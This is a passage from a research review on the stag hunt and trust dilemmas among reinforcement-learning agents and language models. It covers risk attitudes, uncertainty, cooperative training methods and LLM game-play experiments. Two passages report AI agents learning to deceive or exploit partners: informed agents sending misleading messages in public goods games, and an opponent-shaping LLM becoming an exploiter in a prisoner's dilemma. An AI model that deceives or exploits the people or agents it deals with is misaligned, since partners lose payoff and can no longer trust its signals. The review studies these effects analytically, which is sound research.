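The experiments are hard to interpret because the sign of β means different things in the theory and the main experiment. In the theory, a positive β means risk aversion. In the main experiment, Ganguly and colleagues call β = 1 "risk-seeking" and β = −1 "risk-averse", although a positive β still damps the updates and a negative one amplifies them. With a noisy partner, agents with damped updates hunted stag more than 92% of the time, and agents with amplified updates did so about 10% of the time. Ordinary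 PPO learners hunted stag about 75% of the time.

In a separate comparison, β = 1 and β = 2 are again labelled "risk-averse". With 40% partner noise, cooperation in these groups fell to about 0.5, while risk-neutral agents and those with β = −1 stayed above 0.9. β = 1 had done best in the first experiment. The most likely explanation for the difference is that the second experiment penalised variable returns instead of damping updates. If so, the result supports the argument about hedging. But risk-neutral agents also cooperated well in heavy noise, whereas the paper argues for a new method on the grounds that their cooperation collapses.

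The partner in the main experiment drew a new random mix of stag and hare at every step, and it wasn't learning either. If the draw favours neither animal, the partner hunts stag half the time on average, and always hunting stag is a good policy only if the threshold is below 1/2. Ganguly and colleagues don't state the payoffs they used, so a high rate of stag hunting could be successful cooperation or a failure to notice an unreliable partner.

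### Failed cooperation or sound insurance?

When agents play with partners they trained with, the safe choice is hard to defend. The risk-averse agents of Slumbers and colleagues earned 31 points while others earned 118 to 141, and the cautious pairs of Gonzales and colleagues earned a third as much as the bolder pairs. The rules allowed both groups to hunt together. Both papers still present the safe outcome as a success, on the grounds that an agent may meet a partner it doesn't know.

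Whether it is worth gathering plants to guard against partners who won't hunt depends on how many partners would. Slumbers and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate. Suppose that a Nash agent paired with a plant gatherer were gored every time it would otherwise have met the stag. It would score about −63 points, compared with 134 alongside a fellow hunter. Suppose too that a gatherer gets 31 points with either kind of partner. Hunting then scores higher on average if at least 48% of partners hunt. Always gathering plants is therefore reasonable among strangers who mostly do the same, but it gives up points on average in a mixed group with slightly more hunters than gatherers.

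A steadier return with a lower average could well be the right goal for a robot that one bad collision would destroy. But the variance penalty applies to an unusually good catch as well as to a collision, and in a stag hunt the partner bears part of the loss in average return. In the mixed match, the risk-averse agents chose to gather plants, which left the Nash agents to face the stag alone. A score that counts only the cautious agent's return omits its partner's loss.

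An agent can also protect itself while giving up less reward by trying to hunt stag and stopping if its partner doesn't join in. In Liu and Fang's ten-round game, an agent that always hunts hare gets 10 points. One that always hunts stag gets 20 with a willing partner and −100 with an unwilling one, so at least 92% of partners must be willing for it to do better than always hunting hare. The agent that learned to read its partner got 20 with a willing partner and 0.65 with an unwilling one, so it needs only 48% to be willing. This strategy requires more than one round, and the agent must be able to survive a loss in the first.

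## Do other kinds of uncertainty also discourage cooperation?

Other kinds of uncertainty do not always discourage cooperation. Doubt about what a partner will do makes hunting the stag less attractive, but an agent may also be unsure which game it is playing, whether an action was carried out as intended, or whether its interests match its partner's. In experiments, doubt about the game or about shared interests has raised cooperation in some cases and lowered it in others, while errors in carrying out actions have mostly lowered it.

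### Not knowing which game it is

Barfuss and Mann (2022), in *Modeling the effects of environmental and perceptual uncertainty*, had two learning agents play either a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, with an equal chance of each. The payoffs, which also appear in pyCRLD's *Uncertain Social Dilemma*, a software version of the environment, differ only in what a defector gets from a cooperator:

| Game | R | T | P | S |
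|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 6 | 0 | −1 |
| Stag hunt | 5 | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| Average of the two | 5 | 4 | 0 | −1 |

Each agent saw a signal of which game it was in, and the signal was wrong with a probability between 0 and 50%. The agents treated the signal as the truth and learned a separate response to each signal. They learned from averages over unlimited play, so only their starting policies were random.

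With accurate signals, the agents learned to defect in the prisoner's dilemma and usually to cooperate in the stag hunt, for an average payoff of 2.5. A little noise made them worse off, because they still followed their signals and now sometimes defected on each other in a stag hunt. Above a critical level of noise, however, it became stable for both agents to cooperate whatever the signal, which earned each of them 5 every time.

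The payoffs explain this. If the partner always cooperates and an agent sees the signal for a prisoner's dilemma, defecting gains 1 when the signal is right (6 instead of 5) and loses 3 when it is wrong (2 instead of 5), so the agent does better to ignore the signal and cooperate once it is wrong more than 25% of the time. At 50% the signal carries no information, and the agents are in effect playing the average game, which is a trust dilemma.

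The average game is a harder trust dilemma than the original stag hunt, with a belief threshold of 1/2 instead of 1/4. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium at every noise level. The two actions are symmetric in the average game, so at 50% noise about half of random starting points should lead to each outcome. That would give an average payoff of 2.5, the same as for well-informed agents who always cooperate in the stag hunt. Shared noise raises the best result the agents can sustain but makes them less likely to reach it.

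The benefit to both agents disappeared when only one of them had noisy signals. Beyond the critical noise level, that agent always cooperated, while its partner still defected in the prisoner's dilemma. The partner then averages 5.5, and the agent with noisy signals averages 2. The agent with noisy signals can't do better, since it would get 1 by always defecting and less than 2 by following its signals.

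If agents could choose whether to find out which game they were in, they would face another prisoner's dilemma. Two ignorant agents can get 5 each and two informed agents 2.5 each, but if only one is informed, it gets 5.5 and its partner gets 2. Barfuss and Mann suggest that an outside authority may have to control the flow of information to maintain this useful ignorance, because competing individuals are unlikely to evolve it. Unlike this shared noise, the small private errors in a global game leave players fairly sure of the payoffs but unsure what their partners will conclude.

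### When an action goes wrong

An agent that means to hunt stag may hunt hare by mistake. In *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise*, published in August 2026, Mahadew and Shock tested whether it helps to work out what a partner meant to do. Each intended action turned into the opposite one with a fixed probability, which they set at values from 0 to 25%. One type of agent assumed that its partner intended every action. The other treated the partner's intention as hidden and estimated how likely a defection was to be an error.

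The table shows results from preliminary runs of 1,000 rounds, in which pairs of agents of the same type played a repeated prisoner's dilemma (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0). The second column gives the rate of joint cooperation for two agents who always mean to cooperate.

| Error rate | Highest possible cooperation | Inferring intentions: cooperation | Score per round | Face value: cooperation | Score per round |
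|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 92% | 2.85 | 92% | 2.85 |
| 5% | 90% | 82% | 2.80 | 64% | 2.66 |
| 10% | 81% | 74% | 2.76 | 57% | 2.61 |
| 15% | 72% | 37% | 2.36 | 46% | 2.51 |
| 20% | 64% | 13% | 1.89 | 33% | 2.28 |

Inferring intentions helped when errors were rare but hurt when they were common. In the main runs, which were five times as long, cooperation collapsed similarly, from 60% when the error rate was 10% to 25% when it was 15%.

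Cooperation collapsed because the agents planned five rounds ahead, even though they could still tell errors from deliberate defections. At an error rate of 10%, they had learned that a cooperative partner would intend to cooperate again with probability 0.907, which gives a 61% chance of intending to cooperate in all five rounds. At an error rate of 15%, these figures fell to 0.761 and 26%. Each agent therefore expected a deliberate defection and defected first, and its partner correctly took this as deliberate. Cooperation did not collapse in this way against tit-for-tat, a fixed strategy that starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last action. The comparison somewhat favours the inferring agents, because only they knew the true error rate.

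In a stag hunt with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1 for R, T, P and S, the advantage of inferring intentions largely disappeared. The two types of agent did about equally well in self-play, and cooperation declined gradually for both. Against tit-for-tat, the agents that took actions at face value did slightly better when errors were rare.

Mahadew and Shock attribute the difference to the lack of temptation in a stag hunt. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent has to decide whether to retaliate, and it can lose by forgiving an exploiter or by punishing an accident. A stag hunter has no exploiter to deter. It needs to know how often its partner hunts stag, and it can count that without knowing the partner's intentions.

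The payoffs also made this an easy test. Suppose a partner intends to hunt stag with probability q, and each action goes wrong with probability ε. The partner then hunts stag with probability q(1 − ε) + (1 − q)ε. Setting this equal to the belief threshold p* gives the lowest q at which stag is worth choosing:

q = (p* − ε) / (1 − 2ε).

The agent's own errors make no difference, because they shrink the gap between the two options without changing which is better. When p* is 1/2, as in this study, q is 1/2 at any error rate. Other stag hunts are more sensitive:

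| Game | No errors | 5% errors | 10% errors | 25% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barfuss and Mann's stag hunt | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| Mahadew and Shock's stag hunt | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Hunters' table | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Tang and colleagues' game (−10 for a lone stag hunter) | 0.92 | 0.96 | Never worthwhile | Never worthwhile |

Errors therefore push agents towards the risk-dominant action, whichever it is.

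### Trusting a partner by checking less

An agent can also cope with errors by not noticing all of them. Perret, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling trust from cooperation*, define trust as checking a partner's actions less often. In their model, a population of 100 agents plays repeated games lasting 50 rounds on average, and agents tend to copy strategies that earn more. Joint cooperation pays 1 per round, and in most of the analysis it costs 0.25 to check what a partner did. There are five strategies:

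- Two of them, always cooperating and always defecting, need no checks.
- Tit-for-tat checks every round.
- A *truster* plays tit-for-tat until it has seen enough cooperation, which takes about three rounds with a cooperative partner. After that it checks in only 25% of rounds and otherwise cooperates. If it catches a defection, it goes back to tit-for-tat for good.
- A *betrayer* cooperates until the partner would trust it, and then always defects.

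Without errors, adding trusters and betrayers made little difference to cooperation in stag hunts. Tit-for-tat players got cooperation started, and then agents that always cooperate took over, because checking lowers an agent's payoff and they never check.

When actions could fail, the two additional strategies did increase cooperation in stag hunts, at error rates up to 10%. A single mistake can make two tit-for-tat players retaliate against each other. If a partner errs in 5% of rounds, a tit-for-tat player sees an error about every 20 rounds, but a truster that has relaxed its checks notices one only about every 80 rounds. Errors were still harmful overall because constant defectors became more common as the error rate rose.

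This fits the finding that inferring intentions helped little in a stag hunt. Perret and colleagues compared trusters with tit-for-tat, which retaliates for every error, whereas Mahadew and Shock's face-value agents learned how their partners behaved on average. An agent that already tolerates occasional defections gains less from another reason to forgive them.

Checking in only 4% of rounds raised cooperation further in stag hunts but lowered it in the prisoner's dilemma, probably because betrayal is profitable only in the prisoner's dilemma. In a stag hunt, a betrayer gets T instead of the larger R in each unchecked round, so it hurts itself as well as its partner.

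### Not knowing whether interests align

Orzan, Acar and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent Cooperation and Deception in Public Good Games*, studied agents that were unsure whether cooperation was in their interest. In the two-player version, each agent has 4 coins and either invests them all or keeps them. The game multiplies the invested coins by a factor f and splits the result equally. An agent gets 2f coins back from its own investment whatever its partner does, so it should invest if f is above 2 and keep its coins if f is below 2. When f is between 1 and 2, the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

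No value of f produces a trust dilemma, because greed and fear both equal 4 − 2f. A self-interested agent's best choice therefore never depends on what it expects of its partner, so a fall in cooperation when f is high can't come from fear that the partner will defect.

Both agents saw f with a random error whose standard deviation was 0.5. At f = 2.5, they invested 76% of the time, down from 100% when they knew f exactly. At f = 1.5, they invested 20% of the time, up from 2%. The uncertainty made agents treat the two games more alike.

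A larger error, with a standard deviation of 2, had a stronger effect in a later experiment. In *Emergent Cooperation under Uncertain Incentive Alignment*, Orzan, Acar and colleagues (2024) drew pairs from a pool of ten agents and trained them on values of f from 0.5 to 3.5. The last column below gives the calculated investment rate for an ideal agent that sees only one noisy reading of f and wants as many coins as possible.

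| f | f known | f uncertain | f uncertain, with imagined self-play | Ideal agent, f uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 9% | 31% | 23% |
| 1.0 | 2% | 12% | 36% | 31% |
| 1.5 | 78% | 16% | 45% | 40% |
| 3.5 | 98% | 40% | 78% | 77% |

At f = 3.5, even the ideal agent invests only 77% of the time, because it sometimes sees a reading below 2. That accounts for a little over a third of the drop from 98% to 40%. The rest occurs because the agents fail to learn the best response to noisy readings.

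In the fourth column, 90% of an agent's reward came from an imagined game against itself. A copy would match its choice, so investing looks attractive whenever f seems to be above 1. The close match with the ideal agent is therefore partly luck, because this method changes the agent's goal without giving it better information. Giving agents reputations also raised investment, to 65% at f = 3.5.

At f = 1.5, uncertainty raised investing in the 2023 experiment but lowered it in the 2024 one. Agents that knew f invested at very different rates in the two experiments. In 2024, they invested 78% of the time, although keeping the coins paid more. Orzan and colleagues suggest that training on many games in which investing pays may have influenced the agents' behaviour in this one.

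### When the better-informed agent can send messages

The 2023 experiments also let agents send messages, which had no meaning until the agents learned to use them. When both agents were uncertain, messages raised investing at f = 1.5 from 20% to 54%. Investing reached 65% when the agents also kept a statistical model of the possible values of f.

Messages had a more troubling effect when one agent knew f and the other observed it with noise that had a standard deviation of 2. Only the informed agent could send messages. The table gives the share of games in which each agent invested.

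| f | Informed agent, no messages | Uncertain agent, no messages | Informed agent, with messages | Uncertain agent, with messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 17% | 9% | 95% |
| 1.5 | 1% | 36% | 17% | 96% |
| 2.5 | 100% | 61% | 89% | 97% |
| 3.5 | 100% | 80% | 90% | 97% |

The messages led the uncertain agent to invest in almost every game, including those where the informed agent mostly kept its own coins. At f = 1.5, an agent that keeps its coins while the other invests gets 7 coins, and the other gets 3. The changes in the uncertain agent's own choices cost it about half a coin per game, averaged over the four games. Orzan and colleagues call this deception and report that the informed agent's messages did not match its actions. *Learning in public goods games* (2025), the journal version of the study, reaches the same conclusion.

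The uncertain agent would have done better to ignore the messages, but Orzan and colleagues had rewarded agents for letting messages influence their actions, in order to get communication started. The experiment therefore shows that an informed agent can learn to exploit a partner who is inclined to listen, but not that a partner free to stop listening would keep being misled. Keeping a model of the possible values of f gave the uncertain agent some protection, reducing its investing at f = 1.5 from 96% to 64%.

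### Which doubts favour the stag?

An agent that is sure of its own incentives but unsure of its partner's has more reason to hunt hare. If it suspects that some partners would gain by deserting, it can only become less confident that its partner will hunt stag. With the payoffs in the hunters' table, hunting stag stops being worthwhile if more than a third of partners would gain by deserting. Execution errors also favour hunting hare when p* is above 1/2, as it is in the hunters' table, but they favour hunting stag when p* is below 1/2.

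Agents' shared doubt about which game they are playing can favour cooperation, but only if defecting on a cooperator in the stag hunt lowers the defector's payoff by enough. In Barfuss and Mann's stag hunt it lowers the payoff by 3, while in the prisoner's dilemma it raises it by 1. If the defector in the stag hunt got 4.5 instead of 2, the loss would be only 0.5. With uninformative signals, T would then average 5.25, more than the 5 from mutual cooperation, so the agents would defect in both games and get nothing. Accurate signals would have let them cooperate in the stag hunt. Whether risk-neutral agents can sustain cooperation depends on whether R − T is positive when averaged over the games they might be in. If it is, the averages of R − T and P − S determine how confident each agent must be that the other will cooperate.

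Attitudes to risk complicate this rule. *Learning in Multi-Objective Public Goods Games with Non-Linear Utilities* (Orzan, Acar and colleagues, 2024) found that some combinations of risk attitude and uncertainty sustained cooperation where defecting was the better choice, while others sustained defection where cooperating was better. *Learning to Cooperate under Uncertain Incentive Alignment* (Grossi, Orzan and colleagues) reports that uncertainty increased cooperation among risk-neutral and risk-seeking agents in groups of four, but adds that theory has yet to explain the exact conditions under which this happens.

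People's willingness to cooperate seems to depend on the worst possible return as well as the average. In *Voluntary contributions with risky and uncertain marginal returns*, Levati and Morone (2009) found that uncertainty about the returns from a public good did not reduce contributions as long as even the lowest possible return would still benefit the group.

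## What training methods lead agents to take the risk together?

Several methods lead agents to hunt stag together where ordinary learning would leave them hunting hare. Some change the agents' goals so that hunting stag is worthwhile even when an agent is less confident that its partner will join. Others keep the goals and change how agents explore, how much they learn from failures, or how they treat a partner that is still learning. Most of the evidence comes from agents that trained together, so we can infer little from it about how they would do with unfamiliar partners.

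### Sharing the partner's payoff

Peysakhovich and Lerer made agents *prosocial* by giving them a share of their partner's reward. Suppose a hunter adds half of the partner's payoff to its own. For this hunter, the hunters' table becomes:

| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt stag** | 4 + 2 = 6 | 0 + 1.5 = 1.5 |
| **Hunt hare** | 3 + 0 = 3 | 2 + 1 = 3 |

The loss from hunting stag alone falls from 2 to 1.5, because a partner who hunts hare does better without competition. The loss from deserting a stag hunter rises from 1 to 3, because the partner also loses 4 points. The belief threshold is therefore 1.5/(3 + 1.5), or 1/3, which is half its previous value.

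One prosocial agent can be enough to get both to hunt stag, because its partner learns from what it does. The prosocial hunter moves towards stag as long as its partner's probability of hunting stag is above 1/3. Once the prosocial hunter's own probability passes 2/3, a selfish partner does better with stag too. If both follow exact gradients at the same speed, they reach stag whenever the average of their starting probabilities is above the average of their two thresholds, which is 1/2 for this pair. The selfish pair that started at 0.8 and 0.5 ended up hunting hare, but would hunt stag if either of them were prosocial.

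The next table gives the chance of reaching stag from a random start when the weights on the two payoffs add up to one, as in Peysakhovich and Lerer's formula. This constraint keeps the learning speed the same.

| Weight on partner's payoff, relative to own | Threshold | One prosocial agent | Two prosocial agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 22% | 22% |
| Half | 0.33 | 50% | 78% |
| Equal | 0.17 | 65% | 94% |

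Training agents to weight a partner's payoff equally with their own at least halves how likely the partner must be to cooperate before cooperating is the better choice, and this holds in any trust dilemma. In the stag hunt where a lone stag hunter gets −10, the required probability falls from 0.92 to 0.38.

Peysakhovich and Lerer proved that a single agent can guarantee the stag outcome if it gives enough weight to its partner's payoff. In the hunters' table, that weight must be more than twice the weight on its own payoff, so that the agent prefers stag whatever the partner does. If the payoff for hare is the same whether or not the partner also hunts hare, the agent has to ignore its own payoff. They recommend weighting the partner's payoff no more than the agent's own, because an agent that gives it more weight may give up more than its partner gains.

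In their two-player experiments, the payoff was 2 for hunting together and 1 for foraging, while the payoff for hunting alone varied. Making one agent prosocial worked almost as well as making both prosocial. In groups of five where four agents each played only with a central fifth, making the central agent prosocial greatly improved the group's chances of hunting together. When all five played with one another, making one agent prosocial had little effect.

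Prosocial rewards also failed in a "weak-link" game, where effort lowers an agent's own payoff and the group's success depends on the agent that tries least. Coordination was poor even when all five agents were prosocial and the reward for success was high. One agent's extra effort benefits nobody until the other four match it, and four agents choosing at random among the game's six effort levels have only a 1 in 1,296 chance of all picking the highest.

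In the grid-world stag hunt, a single prosocial agent made little difference, because an agent that the stag chases still learns to avoid it. If both agents are prosocial, each also has a reason to save the other from being gored. One prosocial agent did help in Harvest, where picking a young plant gives 1 point to the picker, but picking a ripe one gives 2 points to both agents. Untrained agents often find ripe plants by chance, so they can easily learn that waiting earns more points.

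The method requires an agent to observe its partner's rewards, which add noise to its own reward and can slow learning. It also requires a partner that adapts. Peysakhovich and Lerer say an agent does better by being selfish if its partner will not learn to hunt.

### Guilt

Agents can also be trained to avoid disappointing their partners. In *Theory of Mind with Guilt Aversion Facilitates Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, Nguyen, Venkatesh and colleagues (2020) trained agents that estimate what payoff the partner expects. If the partner gets less, the agent's reward falls by the shortfall multiplied by θ, its sensitivity to guilt.

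Suppose that in the hunters' table the partner hunts hare and expects 2.5. If the agent also hunts hare, the partner gets 2, which is 0.5 less than it expected, and the agent's payoff is 2 − 0.5θ. If the agent hunts stag, the partner gets 3, so the agent feels no guilt but catches nothing and gets 0. The agent therefore prefers stag when θ is above 4. But if the partner expects only 2, hunting hare together disappoints nobody and remains an equilibrium. Guilt can rule out that equilibrium only when an agent thinks its partner expects more than 2.

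Nguyen and colleagues set the guilt weight θ to 200 and multiplied every payoff in the hunters' table by ten. Guilt-averse agents that kept updating their view of the partner's expectations learned to hunt stag from more starting points than those that did not. But at that setting, one point of the partner's disappointment outweighs 200 points of the agent's own payoff, so the experiment provides little evidence about milder guilt.

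They also built a 4 × 4 grid world with the hunters' payoffs. Ordinary PPO learners didn't learn to cooperate, even when they started next to the stag. Guilt-averse agents did, even when they started next to the hares, and from there they learned faster than agents trained to dislike unequal payoffs. But the researchers helped the guilt-averse agents considerably by telling them at the end of each episode whether each agent had followed a cooperative policy.

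### Switching between efficiency and fairness

McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2021), in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, studied a learner that switches between two goals, efficiency (raising the pair's total payoff) and fairness (reducing the difference between the two payoffs). It plays a repeated game with a strategy that depends on the previous round. At each learning step, it considers a small random change to the strategy and keeps it if it serves the current goal. The learner always pursues efficiency when the two payoffs are equal, and becomes more likely to pursue fairness as they move apart.

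The table shows how often pairs reached an approximately efficient outcome, which in these stag hunts means hunting stag together.

| Payoffs (R, S, T, P) | Two selfish learners | One switching learner, one selfish |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 0, 3, 2 (hunters' table) | 38% | 60% |
| 5, 1, 4, 2 | 63% | 90% |

The switching learner can help a pair avoid hare in the hunters' table, but it can't move them to stag once both hunt hare. Two hare hunters earn 4 points between them. If one starts hunting stag, the total drops to 3, so a learner pursuing efficiency won't make the change. Prosocial agents with equal weights face the same obstacle because they also judge the change by the total. In the second game, the same change raises the total from 4 to 5, so the obstacle doesn't arise.

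Caring about fairness protects the learner from exploitation in other games. In a prisoner's dilemma, most learners that cared only about the total payoff ended up cooperating with a selfish partner that defected. The switching learner and a selfish partner cooperated in over 99% of runs, compared with 6% for two selfish learners. McAvoy and colleagues tuned the learner's tolerance for inequality separately for each game but report similar results with a single setting.

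### Practising on altered payoffs

A pair can also learn to hunt stag in a game where doing so is easy, then move to the real one. Tang and colleagues do this by *reward randomization*:

1. List the events that earn or lose points, such as meeting the monster alone in Monster-Hunt.
2. Draw many random sets of values for these events, and train a separate pair of agents on each.
3. Test every pair on the true payoffs and keep the best one.
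4. Continue training that pair on the true payoffs.

In the two-action game, a quarter of random payoff tables make stag the better action whatever the partner does. Another quarter have both pure equilibria of a stag hunt, and half of random starts in these tables lead to stag. A pair therefore learns to hunt stag in about three draws out of eight, slightly below the 40% given by Tang and colleagues' theorem. At least one of ten draws almost always produces a pair that hunts stag, however severe the true penalty for hunting alone. Ten random restarts with the true payoffs succeed only about 13% of the time when that penalty is −10. Once both agents hunt stag reliably, neither gains by changing, so further training on the true payoffs does not undo what they learned.

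In Monster-Hunt, reward randomization consistently found a better strategy than six alternatives, including sharing rewards equally and giving agents a bonus for visiting new situations. In Escalation, removing the penalty for being deserted was enough to get agents to take the risk together, and they needed no further training. The next table shows results from two versions of Agar.io. In the aggressive version, agents lose no points when another player eats part of them.

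| Version | Training | Reward | Joint hunts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Many pairs, true payoffs | 3.8 | 1.9 |
| Standard | Reward randomization | 4.3 | 2.0 |
| Aggressive | Many pairs, true payoffs | 3.3 | 0.0 |
| Aggressive | Reward randomization | 8.9 | 2.0 |

The gain in the standard version was modest. In the aggressive version, some of the gain came from agents taking turns letting each other eat part of them, which is cooperation but not a stag hunt.

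The designer has to know which events matter, control both agents' rewards during training, and pay for many training runs. These requirements are reasonable for a team of robots from one manufacturer, but not for a single agent that must learn alongside unfamiliar agents.

### Learning less from failures

Untrained partners act at random, so an agent that treats early failures as evidence that stag is a bad choice may give up on it too soon. *Hysteretic* learning, which dates from 2007, uses two learning rates. *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) explains that the agent adjusts its estimate of an action's value by a larger fraction when the result is better than expected than when it is worse.

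If an agent's learning rate for bad results is a tenth of its rate for good ones, its estimates settle where they would if its partner's odds of hunting stag were ten times as high. The hunters' threshold of 2/3 corresponds to odds of 2 to 1, so this agent needs odds of only 1 to 5, or a probability of 1/6.

The drawback is that the learner also discounts low rewards caused by chance. An action that gives a reward of 4 or 0 with equal probability averages 2, but this learner would value it at about 3.6. *Lenient Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes that hysteretic learners are known to settle on poor joint policies when rewards are random.

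*Lenient* learning reduces this problem by making the optimism temporary. In the version described in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), each action has a "temperature" T that falls as the agent repeats the action. The agent ignores a bad result with probability

1 − exp(−KT),

where K sets the overall leniency. If KT starts at 2 and falls by 10% with each update, the agent ignores 86% of bad results at first, 22% after 20 updates and 1% after 50. In the hunters' table, its threshold would start at about 0.21 and rise back towards 0.67. The pair therefore has a limited time in which to become reliable stag hunters. Ganguly and colleagues argue that both kinds of learning help agents discover cooperation but offer no principled way to keep it going, which is the purpose of their own damped updates.

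Later methods apply the same idea to neural-network policies. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient*, stopped agents from learning from any result worse than expected. Their method beat strong alternatives on 13 of 19 tasks and matched them on the rest. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, showed that such optimism can be expressed as risk-seeking, using the entropic risk measure. In a small grid world, their optimistic agents spent most of their time at the best location, where a partner's mistake would lose them 10 points, while risk-neutral agents mostly stayed at a safer one. In a task where two agents balance a ball on a table, the advantage over hysteretic learning was small (169.2 against 167.9).

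In Zhang and colleagues' tests, both agents receive the same reward, so neither can take a safe payoff and leave the other with nothing. Optimism helped the agents find a risky joint action, but the tests don't show whether it would keep a partner from deserting.

### Shaping a partner that is still learning

An ordinary learner treats its partner as part of the environment. In *opponent shaping*, the agent also considers how its actions will change what the partner learns. The best-known early method, LOLA (2018), calculates the effect of an agent's action on the partner's next update, which requires knowing the partner's learning rule. In later methods, the agent learns how its partner responds by playing with it through many of the partner's updates.

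Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, adapted this approach to a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, and tested it on a repeated stag hunt (R = 4, S = 0, T = 3, P = 1). The partner updated its policy after every 20-round episode. The "shaper" updated only after five episodes, to increase its total reward across them, and it saw a running count of past outcomes.

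A longer horizon can give the shaper a reason to hunt stag even when doing so lowers its score in the current episode. If the partner hunts stag 30% of the time, the shaper earns 0.4 points a round less by hunting stag than by hunting hare, or 8 points less an episode. If the partner learns to hunt stag as a result, the shaper then earns 4 points a round instead of the 1 it would get if both hunted hare, a gain of 60 points an episode. A learner that considers only the current episode doesn't take this later gain into account.

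Without a shaper, nine runs in ten ended with both agents hunting hare, and the average payoff was 1.30. With a shaper, all five runs ended with both hunting stag, and each agent averaged 3.96. The shaper needed no prosocial reward because it also benefited when its partner cooperated. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same method produced an exploiter that averaged 3.96 while its partner got 0.10, so an agent's success at shaping in a stag hunt is not evidence that it is benevolent.

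The game was also a fairly easy trust dilemma, with a threshold of 1/2. The game in *Governing Strategic Dynamics* (2025) had the same threshold (R = 5, S = 0, T = 3, P = 2), and three learning methods reached stag in all 30 runs. The paper suggests that this game may have favoured one of the three methods, which failed in another coordination game. Advantage Alignment, a newer form of shaping, can handle more than two agents. Under the formula in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026), an agent favours actions that benefit others when its own results so far have been better than expected, and actions that harm them when its results have been worse. The paper describes the method as suited to complex environments, but a two-action stag hunt does not test that claim.

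### Partners with different training

An objection to all these methods is that partners may fail to cooperate with a trusting agent, as erratic partners did with the stag hunters trained by Gonzales and colleagues.

How much an agent loses by trusting its partner depends partly on whether the training method changed the agent's goal. Suppose a hunter that adds half of its partner's payoff to its own meets one that hunts stag 40% of the time. It will hunt stag and average 1.6 points, when hunting hare would bring it 2.4. Its partner gains 2.2 points, so the pair is better off, but the trusting agent loses 0.8 and has no reason to stop. An agent trained by reward randomization ends up maximizing only its own true payoff. If it can keep learning, it will go back to hare, but if its policy is fixed, it may keep hunting stag alone.

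Few of the methods have faced partners from outside their own training:

| Method | Partners in stag hunt tests | Cross-play? |
|---|---|---|
| Prosocial rewards | Selfish or prosocial agents, learning at the same time | No |
| Guilt | Copies, and groups of simple adaptive agents | No, but mixed groups |
| Switching goals | Selfish or switching agents, learning at the same time | No |
| Reward randomization | Held-out agents from the same pool | Yes, within the pool |
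| Opponent shaping | One ordinary learner, trained alongside | No |

In the guilt experiment, the simple agents became more likely to hunt stag after both players had made the same choice, and less likely when their choices had differed. Adding one guilt-averse agent to a small group of simple agents raised the average reward.

Tang and colleagues trained their adaptive agents, including the one they tested in Monster-Hunt, with the varied partners that reward randomization produces. In Agar.io, they made the test harder by replacing the partner halfway through an episode. When a competitive partner replaced a cooperative one, the adaptive agent averaged 0.7 points in the second half, compared with 0.8 for an agent trained only to compete and −0.2 for one trained only to cooperate. When a cooperative partner replaced a competitive one, it averaged 2.5, compared with 1.1 for the competitor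 and 3.6 for the cooperator. The adaptive agent avoided most of the loss from misplaced trust but missed some of the benefit when trust was justified.

The held-out partners came from the same training process as the familiar ones, so the agent had probably seen similar behaviour before. The agent also needs time to watch its partner. Tang and colleagues note that the method cannot work in a game played only once.

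## How do language models play trust dilemmas?

Recent language models mostly hunt stag with a partner they know nothing about, but do so less often if they learn that the partner reasons differently from them. The evidence comes from five models and only ten answers per question. A much larger comparison includes two stag hunts but doesn't report how often any model hunted stag.

### The game in a prompt

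To test a language model, an experimenter puts the payoffs in a prompt, asks for a choice, and measures how often the model chooses stag. The model doesn't train on the game, so its choice depends on the prompt and on what it learned beforehand. If the game has several rounds, the prompt also lists what both players did earlier.

The prompts in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* describe the payoffs in sentences and state the number of rounds. Two letters, such as J and F, stand for stag and hare. The software picks the letters at random for each match and shuffles their order every round, so a model's preference for a letter or for the first option won't look like a preference for stag. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, models give a probability for each action instead of choosing one.

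Trying for the stag is much less risky when the game is repeated. Suppose two players use the hunters' table for ten rounds, and the partner either always hunts hare or starts with stag and then copies the other player's last action. A player who also starts with stag and then copies gets 40 points with the copying partner and 18 with the hare hunter. A player who always hunts hare gets 21 with the copying partner and 20 with the hare hunter. Starting with stag is therefore worthwhile if the partner is at least 10% likely to be the copying type, whereas in a single round the partner must be at least 67% likely to hunt stag. After the first round, the model can react to what its partner did, so only its first choice shows how much it trusts a stranger.

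### A large comparison without stag rates

The comparison with the lettered options dates from April 2026 and covers 25 models from seven developers, with 826,990 decisions across 38 games. Sixteen of the models, mostly cheaper ones, played one another and themselves, with five matches planned per pairing in each game. The other nine, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, played only against simple programs, once each. Two of the games are stag hunts, one using the hunters' table and the other its "risky" version.

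The paper groups the stag hunts with four other "coordination" games and reports how often the two players made the same choice. The models' rates are similar, from 62% to 85%. But two players who both hunt hare match as often as two who both hunt stag, so the rate doesn't show which they chose. The same problem arises when the partner is one of the three programs written for coordination games. One always picks stag, one always picks hare, and one alternates. A model that always hunts stag matches them 100%, 0% and 50% of the time, averaging 50%, the same as a model that always hunts hare.

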